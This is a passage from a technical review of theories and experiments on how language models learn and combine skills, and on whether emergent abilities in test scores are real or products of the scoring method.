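Later work suggests that models learn single facts gradually. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted invented facts into a model's training text. Each exposure made the model more likely to complete the fact correctly, but part of the gain faded. If a fact appears too rarely, these gains can fade between exposures before the model learns it properly. Such forgetting could produce something like the minimum number of examples that the quantization model assumes for each skill, even if knowledge doesn't come in indivisible units.

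Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Counting documents gives a rough estimate for a fact, but it is much less clear which passages to count for a skill such as finding an unusual software flaw. Frequency may also not be all that matters for such a skill.

### When frequency does not set the order

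*Physics of Skill Learning* shows that the training algorithm can change how long a model takes to learn a rare skill. Basic gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a skill that is ten times rarer produces one-tenth of the gradient and takes about ten times as long to learn. Language models usually train with methods such as Adam, which rescale the steps. In an extreme version of this rescaling, every parameter moves by the same fixed amount, and the gradient determines only the direction.

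Until the network learns a common skill, that skill's large gradient determines the direction of almost every step. Once the network has learned it, that gradient shrinks and the rarer skill's gradient can produce full-size steps. This produces the domino effect described earlier. When the researchers trained a network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other, the rarer task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one.

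Their Domino model takes this to its limit by assuming that a network learns skills one after another and spends the same time on each. With the frequencies from the parity experiment (α = 0.4), the original theory implies that the rarest of 500 subtasks takes about 6,000 times as long to learn as the most common one, while the Domino model implies 500 times as long. This may help explain why rare subtasks in that experiment took less extra time than Michaud and colleagues had predicted.

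The two models also predict different rates at which loss falls during training. The original theory gives an exponent of α/(α+1), while the Domino model gives α. When the researchers used the best-performing versions of Adam to train real networks on parity tasks, the exponents tended to fall between these two values.

The Geometry model is less strict because it lets a network's ability at a skill take any value. It treats each skill as a direction in parameter space, and ability as the distance the network has moved in that direction. The model still produces power laws. In a simulation of 1,000 skills with frequencies inversely proportional to their rank, loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34 as the number of parameters grew. DeepMind's Chinchilla language models have about the same exponent, whereas the original theory would predict an exponent of zero for the simulated frequencies.

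When a network has more skills to learn than parameters, some of these directions overlap, and progress on one skill can help or damage another. In the simulations, performance on some skills fell below random guessing because learning common skills moved the network in the opposite direction. A model could therefore lose a rare ability while its average loss improved.

Whether a network learns a skill can also depend on what else it has learned. *On the creation of narrow AI* tested this with a parity task on 16 digits that combined four simpler tasks on four digits each. Of 40 networks trained on both the full task and the simpler ones, 27 learned the full task. None of the 40 networks trained only on the full task learned it within two billion examples.

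For those networks, including the simpler tasks mattered more than the share of examples devoted to the hard one. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad collection of text. But the result shows how a specialised ability could depend on seemingly unrelated general training.

The same study found that skills can be separate in a network's behaviour without being separate inside the network. The researchers removed neurons to delete one combined task while keeping another. In many networks, a little more training on only the task they had kept partly restored the deleted one. A quantum might therefore be a pattern spread across many shared neurons, which would make it hard to find or remove.

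### Do different models learn in the same order?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested this on language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using 91 simple tasks such as copying a word, naming a country's capital, or changing a verb to its "-ing" form and putting it in uppercase. For each model, the researchers recorded when accuracy on each task first reached 80%.

The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Copying came early, then simple changes to words, then tasks that needed knowledge, such as translation. Two models from the same project had a correlation of 0.87, even though one had trained on a mix heavy in computer code and the other mainly on ordinary language.

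This supports the theory's assumption of a common order, at least for basic skills. But the order was much less consistent when the researchers defined success relative to each model's best score rather than as a fixed accuracy. The saved versions of the models were also tens of billions of training tokens apart, too far to tell whether an ability appeared suddenly or grew over a long period.

Combined tasks usually reached the threshold no earlier than their parts, as expected if the parts are prerequisites. But in 22 of 76 cases, the combined task reached it before at least one part. A model may find a shortcut, or the part may be harder to show on its own than as a step in another task. So a list of apparent prerequisites doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn next.

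### Recovering units from a network

Minniti and colleagues went further and tried to rebuild a network from the units it had learned. They chose a task with well-understood rules, turning numerals into English words, so 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". A three-layer transformer learned the task from 300 examples.

The researchers measured how much each stage of training reduced the loss on each word the network had to predict. They then looked for sets of predictions that improved at the same times. The method required every prediction to be either in a set or outside it, but it did not require the improvement to be sudden. Of the 13 sets it found, three improved almost entirely before the first saved version of the network, and the others improved at different stages between about 250 and 1,500 training steps.

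From these sets, the researchers built a simplified network and fitted it to 200 saved versions of the original. The simplified network had 36% as many parameters and chose the same word as the original 84.7% of the time. Of its 39 working components, 23 closely matched a simple description, such as the preceding word or the position in the answer. Units that appeared later tended to be useful less often, as the theory predicts.

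A related experiment with parity tasks shows what learning a polygenic example might look like. The researchers combined two skills in one task. The loss dropped to an intermediate level when the network learned one skill, then dropped again when it learned the other.

The number-naming task is also a small example of an average hiding a rare skill. A larger, ten-layer transformer got 84.9% of a balanced set of numbers completely right, but only 61.7% of numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3,002. The 300 training examples contained little evidence of how to handle those zeros. When the researchers gave the network extra training signals based on the steps of a hand-written program, its scores rose to 94.7% on the balanced set and 89.0% on numbers with zeros in the middle.

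This is one of the most direct attempts to recover quanta from a transformer, but the task follows a short list of known rules. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the method on ordinary language or a large language model. They say it is unclear how well the picture fits complex skills that develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

### Theories without separate pieces

Other theories derive the same kind of scaling law from gradual improvement. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed one based on the geometry of data. Real data has many measurable features but varies in fewer independent ways. If it varies in d independent ways, we can picture it as a d-dimensional surface and the network as a patchwork that covers it.

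More parameters allow smaller patches. With N parameters, the width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). If each patch fits the surface with a flat piece, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as

N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions. In this account, a larger network approximates the whole surface in finer detail, and no skill appears at a single moment.

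In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri and colleagues extended the approach to the amount of data and related the exponents to the spectrum of a kernel, a mathematical measure of how similarly a learning system treats two inputs. The spectrum breaks the function the system must learn into patterns, from those it learns easily to those it learns slowly. If the strength of these patterns falls as a power law, the error does too.

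The kernel theory resembles the quantization model. Both add up many components, most of which the network has not yet learned, and both derive a power law from the unlearned ones. They differ in that the network learns each component gradually in the kernel theory and all at once in the quantization model. A smooth average loss cannot distinguish them, however precisely someone measures it, because both theories predict one.

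Someone who tests one ability directly could extrapolate from partial success if the ability grew gradually, but might get little warning if it appeared suddenly.

### Observations that could separate the theories

A useful measure of how abruptly a model learns a skill is the time it takes to reach 90% of the skill's full strength divided by the time it takes to reach 10%. In a simple kernel model, the share of a pattern learned by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is its learning rate, so this ratio is about 22 for any λ. The S-shaped curve that Nam and colleagues derived for parity is much steeper. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, the ratio is only about 1.9.

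The test only works on examples that depend mainly on one skill. It also needs versions of the model saved close together during training, and a measure of strength that does not itself create a jump.

Another test would be to train many models of the same size. Michaud and colleagues suggest using several random starting points to see whether the apparent jumps on single tokens are real. Near the transition, most runs should have either a high or a low loss on the relevant examples if the skill is discrete, and an intermediate loss if it grows gradually. The average across runs could look smooth in both cases, so the individual results would be more informative.

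Researchers could also change the data. If skill frequencies determine the scaling law, changing them should change the exponent even when the tasks stay the same. If the geometry of the data determines it, the exponent should depend on the number of dimensions instead. Minniti and colleagues tested the first prediction with parity tasks. For each of three frequency patterns, the exponent for network size was within 6% of the predicted value. The exponents for data were up to 27% off and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted. Repeating the experiment with ordinary text would be harder, because adding examples of a skill usually also changes the text's subject matter and variety.

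## How can new abilities come from combining ordinary skills?

Most of what people ask language models to do takes several skills at once. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, may require reading code, tracing causes and guessing what the programmer meant. A model can have every skill a task needs and still fail to combine them. If it later gets better at combining skills, it gains many new abilities without learning any new skills.

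Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to explain why lower loss should make a model better at combining skills. They assume the scaling law for loss and use only statistics beyond that, so their theory does not depend on how a network learns.

### Skills, texts and questions

The theory uses a bipartite graph, a diagram with two groups of points and lines only between the groups. One group represents skills and the other represents pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. Lines connect each text to all the skills a reader needs to understand it. Arora and Goyal assume that each text needs k skills, drawn at random from the full list, but the theory doesn't require knowing what the skills are.

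Multiple-choice questions about each text measure whether a model has understood it. One example is the question of who "they" refers to in a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person has no doubt that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question, all of it reducible.

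Arora and Goyal connect these questions to training by also assuming that a model's average loss on them stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its reducible loss on ordinary text. They prove a related result for some rather artificial questions, but for natural questions, the bound remains an assumption.

### Why failures cannot pile up on a few skills

A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts needing that skill on which it answers correctly. If a model fails on 10% of all texts, those failures might be spread evenly across skills, or they might all involve the same few. Because the model has trained on similar text, its failures could depend on the graph linking skills to texts in ways nobody can describe.

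Arora and Goyal therefore prove a result that holds for every possible set of failed texts. There are enormously many such sets. But for any one of them, random lines are extremely unlikely to connect it to a large group of skills much more often than expected. When the second effect outweighs the first, a pile-up almost certainly exists nowhere in the graph. The condition is

H(θ) < kθ [αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))]

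Here θ is the share of failed texts, and H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) reflects the number of ways to choose the failed texts. If the condition holds, at least a fraction 1 − α of skills have a failure rate of at most βθ.

With θ = 10%, k = 8 and α = 20%, the condition holds once β exceeds about 3.1. At least 80% of skills then have a failure rate of 31% or less. If each text needs 16 skills, this limit on the failure rate drops to about 24%, because each text links more skills.

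To extend the result to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal randomly join texts two at a time. Each combined text needs 2k skills, which they treat as k random pairs. The model fails a combined text if it fails either half, so its failure rate at most doubles. If the loss then halves, the failure rate returns to its old level, and the same inequality gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills as it did for single skills.

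### What a tenfold scale-up is supposed to bring

For the link between size and loss, they use the scaling law of DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Making both ten times larger roughly halves the last two terms, which make up the reducible loss. So if one model is reasonably competent at single skills, a model with ten times the parameters and data should be at least about as competent at pairs. Another tenfold increase in both should extend this to sets of four, and another to sets of eight. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with N × D, so each step takes about 100 times as much.

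The overall loss shows little of this. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, of which 0.25 is reducible. After a tenfold scale-up, the loss is 1.73, a drop of less than 7%, but the guarantee that applied to single skills now applies to pairs.

The speed of this progression depends on the fitted exponents. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, halving the reducible loss would take more than 4,000 times as many parameters.

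The proof also covers something weaker than what people usually mean by combining skills. The two texts in a joined pair can be unrelated, so a model can succeed by understanding each one separately. *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, sets a stricter standard, with problems that a model cannot solve by applying each skill separately. The guarantee also covers most sets of skills without specifying which ones, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that a model may never learn many of the combinations.

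### More combinations than a corpus can show

If models can handle most combinations, they must handle many that they have never seen. A list of 1,000 skills contains

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 × 10^12

different sets of five. Cut into passages of 100 tokens, a training text of 10 trillion tokens gives 100 billion passages. If each shows one set of five skills, together they cover at most 1.2% of the sets. A model that succeeded on half of all randomly chosen sets could not have copied most of its answers.

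The argument is weaker if ordinary passages use many skills. A passage that uses 20 skills contains 15,504 sets of five, so 100 billion such passages could in principle cover every possible set. Settling the question requires estimating how often the skills actually occur.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can combine ordinary language skills in a short passage. It uses 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and dueling. The tester picks a topic and k skills at random, and the model has to write a passage on that topic, in at most k − 1 sentences, that illustrates every skill. Another model grades the result, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they needed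 more than seven minutes per question on average.

The table shows the percentage of sets on which GPT-4 gave full marks to the best of a model's three attempts. The stricter version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill if the text names it.

| Model and version | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
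| GPT-4, harsher | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, harsher | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B, original | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

Scores fall from left to right partly because every part of an answer must be correct. But the gaps between models were much wider than on general leaderboards. Xwin-LM-70B had narrowly beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a popular ranking at the time, yet it got full marks on only 22% of the three-skill sets, compared with 68% for GPT-4.

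Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of GPT-4's successes could have been copies. In RedPajama, an open collection of training text, each of the less common skills appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences on average, and each topic in at most 0.22%. With 50 billion sentences, and if skills occur independently, the expected number of matches for a given topic and five skills is

0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

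So the text would contain an example for at most 7% of the five-skill sets, while GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. For six-skill sets, the text would cover at most 0.1%, while GPT-4 succeeded on 8%. Yu and colleagues concluded that more than a third of the five-skill successes, and most of the six-skill ones, were new combinations.

This conclusion rests on small samples. The harsher scores use only those of the original 100 sets that contain no common skill, which would be about 40 sets of five skills and 30 sets of six. GPT-4's scores of 12% and 8% would then mean that it succeeded on about five and three sets, respectively.

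### Learning to combine

A training experiment provides better evidence. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2-13B extra training on up to about 14,000 short texts that GPT-4 had written for this kind of test. The training texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the model on combinations of other kinds of skills, such as logic, common sense and reasoning about what people believe. The table shows the percentage of texts that earned full marks.

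| Extra training | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| Single skills | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 |
| Single skills and pairs | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 |
| Single skills, pairs and triples | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the single-skill score but hardly changed the three-skill score. Adding pairs and triples then raised the three-skill score from 5% to 37%, while the single-skill score rose by only nine points. Someone who tested skills one at a time would have missed most of this later improvement. The model had not been trained on combinations of the tested kinds of skill, which suggests that combining skills is partly a skill of its own. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) also found that varied combinations make good training material, and got its best results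 from a mixture of examples with one to six skills.

A model may not always need training examples that combine skills in order to use those skills together. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a method that adds a new "word" to a model's vocabulary for each skill it learns. Using this method, a model with three billion parameters learned two kinds of logical argument separately and could then use both in one text without having trained on them together.

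Reinforcement learning can also teach models to combine what they know. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers. Small models trained only on puzzles with three or four numbers also solved longer ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts. The models also solved types of calculation that the researchers had removed from training, but some structures remained harder, apparently because they require more planning ahead. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning used a much wider variety of two- and three-skill sequences in their solutions than models that had imitated worked examples, but not a much wider variety of longer sequences.

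Few Skill-Mix scores have been published for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, so the evidence about them is indirect. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a 2026 post by the software company Arize, reports a roughly tenfold improvement in one year on a test of how many required keywords a model can include in a text. This test requires careful tracking but little integration of different skills. *SkillNet* (2026) tested agents built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents benefited from ready-made packages of instructions but were still weak at finding and combining the right ones from large public collections.

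### Percolation: when separate pieces join up

Arora and Goyal expect competence on combinations of skills to grow gradually, but percolation theory suggests how it could grow suddenly. If someone draws lines at random between scattered points, only small clusters form at first. Past a critical number of lines, the clusters quickly merge into one that contains a large share of the points.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to an artificial language with 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A sentence is valid only if the thing and the property belong together, so a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The model's training data includes only some of the valid pairs. If the data includes men walking, and men and lawyers share other properties in it, the model can infer that lawyers walk too. In the graph, this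 inference is a path from "lawyer" to "walk" through things and properties that are already connected.

With E things and K properties, the large cluster appears after about √(E × K) random connections. Each class here has 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible connections. No single connection matters much, but near the threshold, a few more make many new combinations possible.

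The researchers trained a small transformer on this language. It learned grammar within about 100 training steps, and at around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which verbs fit which subjects and objects. Shortly afterwards it improved at other tasks, such as putting scrambled sentences in order. Learning which descriptions fit which things took longer. When this last stage began, memorising pairs could have given at most 20% accuracy, but the model went on to reach 30–35%, which suggests it was inferring pairs it had not seen.

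Percolation theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties, K, should double the time to this last transition. The measured times for matching descriptions to things fitted that prediction. For unscrambling sentences, however, the time grew as K^1.5, so quadrupling K increased it eightfold. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, and they have not tested the theory on a model trained on ordinary language.

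Two mathematical papers from 2024 developed similar ideas. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* studies when learned skills form one large connected cluster, but assumes that a model learns each skill independently. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* assumes that advanced skills build on basic ones, and that a task becomes possible when paths connect all the skills it needs. This second theory produces sudden transitions as models grow.

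### Do the parts come first?

If models build combined skills from simpler ones, they should learn the simpler ones first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones through training and found that models usually do. In 19 of the 22 exceptions, models learned the combined task before only one of its two parts, and in the other three they learned it before both. All three included the task of giving the first letter of a text, so that task may simply have been hard to demonstrate by itself.

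The same study tested how well progress on simple tasks predicts progress on tasks that combine them. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on each task, then predicted the learning curve of one combined task from the curves of tasks with similar activity. Predictions that drew on both simple and other combined tasks were off by about 11 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with about 24 for predictions that drew only on simple tasks. Progress on simple tasks therefore gave some information about a combined task, but progress on other combined tasks gave considerably more.

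*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a model that has every skill a task requires might still fail at it. The task may have more steps than the model usually handles, it may require switching between skills, or a step may depend on something from much earlier. Tests of single skills don't directly measure any of these difficulties.

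### Real skills do not mix at random

The assumption that skills mix at random is the easiest to challenge. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2023) examined 120 workplace skills and found many one-way dependencies, such as that of programming on mathematics. The skills a text requires also depend on its subject, and an article about contract law rarely requires organic chemistry.

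Suppose, as an extreme case, that the skills belong to ten equal-sized subjects and no text mixes subjects. About 90% of pairs of skills, and 99.99% of sets of five, would then span more than one subject. Low loss would not show whether a model could handle any of those combinations, because no text requires them. Arora and Goyal allow for different kinds of text, such as news and mathematics, but they still assume that skills mix randomly within each kind, and their theory cannot predict which kind a model will improve on fastest.

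Skill-Mix's estimate of new combinations is also weaker if skills don't occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If each skill after the first were twice as likely when the earlier ones were present, sets of five would be 16 times as common. The expected number of matches would rise from 0.07 to about 1.1, leaving no evidence of novelty for five skills. For six skills, it would rise only to 0.03, still below GPT-4's success rate of 0.08.

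Models may be able to combine kinds of skills that rarely appear together in ordinary text. After the full training, Zhao and colleagues' model got full marks on 24% of triples of literary and rhetorical skills, 37% of triples from the other categories, and 33% when the test mixed them all. Mixing categories did not obviously lower the model's score, although the researchers had expected that it might be harder than staying within one. These are short writing exercises, though, and a long technical project might be different.

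### An ability with no rare ingredient

An ability can be rare because it combines ordinary skills that seldom appear together, whereas in the quantization model a rare ability is a single rare skill far down the list. If five skills each appear in one sentence in 70, and do so independently, all five appear together in only about one sentence in 1.7 billion. A model could have ample practice with each skill and almost none with the combination. Its average loss would reflect the five skills but not whether the model could use them together.

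An attack on a computer network could require reading documentation, noticing an inconsistent setting, writing a short script, keeping track of passwords and writing a plausible email. System administrators do all of these things. A checklist of single skills could list all five, each already present in earlier models, and have no entry for the attack.

Such a checklist is more useful for showing that an ability is probably absent. A model that clearly lacks a necessary part is unlikely to manage the whole. But testers can misjudge which parts are necessary, since models have learned some combined tasks before learning their parts. When a model has all the parts, testers still need to test the combination itself.

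Testing all 8.25 trillion sets of five skills from a list of 1,000 would take about 260,000 years at one second per set. Random sampling, as in Skill-Mix, gives a good estimate of how many combinations a model can handle, but that estimate is another average. If one set in a million were dangerous, there would be about eight million dangerous sets, yet a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

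## Are sudden jumps real, or produced by the way answers are scored?

A model can go from almost always failing a task that needs several skills at once to usually succeeding, even while each skill improves slowly. Part of that change comes from the scoring, because many tests give no credit for partly right answers. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how many jumps in test scores are caused by scoring, and whether anyone could have predicted the rest.

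### Abilities missing from smaller models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose well above it. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On the MMLU benchmark, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

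By this definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extending the curve from smaller models. A flat curve can also mislead people about why models fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google later beat chance by scaling its PaLM model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, without making the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

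However, different models can gain the same ability at different sizes. On 14 of the more than 200 tasks in the BIG-Bench test collection, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM's better training data may be one reason.

Wei and colleagues also considered whether the scoring method produces the jumps. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only has to pick an option. They also couldn't tell from the loss at what model size the score would start to rise.

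### Scores that count only perfect answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the scoring explanation into a formula and tested it. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, the probability of a perfect answer is

p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

where ℓ is the model's loss on each token. As ℓ falls smoothly, the share of perfect answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs.

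"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether scoring produces the jumps, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. Accuracy seemed to jump when only a perfect answer counted. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved steadily. The smaller models had scored zero on accuracy because the tests were too small to detect a low success rate. With more questions, these models got some problems completely right.

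More than 92% of the jumps that an earlier survey had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option. That figure would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench tests use those rules. In a more direct test, the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created an apparent jump in image networks that had improved steadily at reading handwritten digits, by giving credit only for sets of digits without a single mistake.

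Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but they did not claim that such abilities are impossible. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

The formula also implies that all-or-nothing scoring does not make a curve steep by itself. If ℓ follows a power law in model size, a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models but does not change its shape on a logarithmic scale. Raising the share of perfect answers from 1% to 50% always requires ℓ to fall by a factor of about 6.6. With the exponent of 0.34 from the Chinchilla scaling law, this would take about 260 times as many parameters. A jump that large within one doubling of model size would require loss on the task to fall much faster than average loss normally does.

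### Twenty steps that must all succeed

The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps. The table shows the chance of completing every step, assuming errors are independent and the model cannot correct them.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

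When a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its score on a test of single steps rises by nine points, but its success rate on a task that requires 20 correct steps rises by 70 points, from 12% to 82%.

For some tasks, partial success does not achieve the goal. An intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to reach a database has not reached it, and a proof with one false step does not establish the theorem. Scoring such tasks as a whole may turn gradual progress into a sudden jump in scores, but the consequences also change suddenly. Step-by-step scores are still useful as a warning, because they show progress while the overall success rate is close to zero.

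Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model gets every step of a 20-step task right in 90% of its attempts and every step wrong in the rest. Its average reliability per step is 90%, and it also completes the whole task 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would complete the task only 12% of the time. Predicting task success from average step reliability can therefore greatly understate what a model can do.

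Correcting mistakes also affects success on tasks with many steps. If a model notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%. Its chance of completing all 20 steps of a task then rises from 12% to 82%. A test that scored only the first try at each step would not show this improvement, because the first-try success rate is still 90%.

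### A threshold in the loss

Other researchers have looked for jumps that remain when scoring gives partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

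On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese translation. For the two exams, the researchers also used a continuous score, the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and still found the threshold.

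The Brier score, however, began to improve before the threshold. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that is always certain of a random option scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve without the model learning anything about the answers. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below the threshold. Some smooth curves that people have used as evidence against emergence may likewise show models becoming less overconfident.

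The threshold may partly reflect models learning how to take a test. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep learning theory, recommends checking whether a jump remains after changing the scoring method, the prompt and the mix of questions, since combining easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold. But question format is not the full explanation, because RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, showed no threshold. Du and colleagues attribute this to RACE's easier questions.

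Two of the four tests are similar exams, and the other two contain the same problems in different languages, which makes their shared threshold less striking. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Among models with a loss above 2.2, scores on all four tests were flat and gave no sign of where they would start to rise. Du and colleagues add that there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

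Abrupt changes also occur in measures that are not based on test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted suddenly at the same time. This is evidence of a real reorganisation in a small model, though not of a sudden gain in any particular useful ability.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

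Picking one of four options takes a single step, so the arithmetic of long answers does not explain why multiple-choice scores are erratic. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to accuracy on each question, for five model families and 12 well-known tests. They found that the wrong options help make the scores erratic.

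The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives the correct option out of everything it could write. It then rescales the listed options' probabilities so that they add up to 1, and counts the answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between the first probability and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only about 40%, and choosing the top option weakened the correlation further. The other tests showed a similar pattern.

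The researchers give the example of a model that assigns a 40% probability to the correct option. The model answers correctly if the other three options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has the remaining 60%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

A larger model can even get a question wrong that a smaller one got right, despite giving the correct answer a higher probability. Suppose the probability of the correct option rises from 2% to 5%, while that of a wrong option rises from 1% to 8%. Most of the remaining probability goes to words that are not options. The loss on the correct answer has improved, but the larger model picks the wrong option because that option is now more probable.

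These shifts do not cancel out over many questions, because their effect depends on whether a wrong option overtakes the correct one. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so a continuous score can still be unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but these probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude even when the correct option has the same probability.

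This explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests. Writing a proof or attacking a network doesn't involve choosing from a list of options, so the explanation does not show that success at those tasks would be equally erratic.

### How many tests follow a predictable curve?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of how scores relate to pretraining loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, followed a curve simple enough to extrapolate to larger models. On each of the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

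The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection appeared to improve faster than models trained on C4, another collection of web text, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

In a comparison of ten tests that two projects had both used, the projects did not always find the same curve. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which had used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

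The 39% figure describes one collection of models and tests. The other 61% did not necessarily hide sudden new abilities, because heavy fluctuation can be noise. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might make more curves predictable, and other researchers have had better results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute when researchers control the conditions closely.

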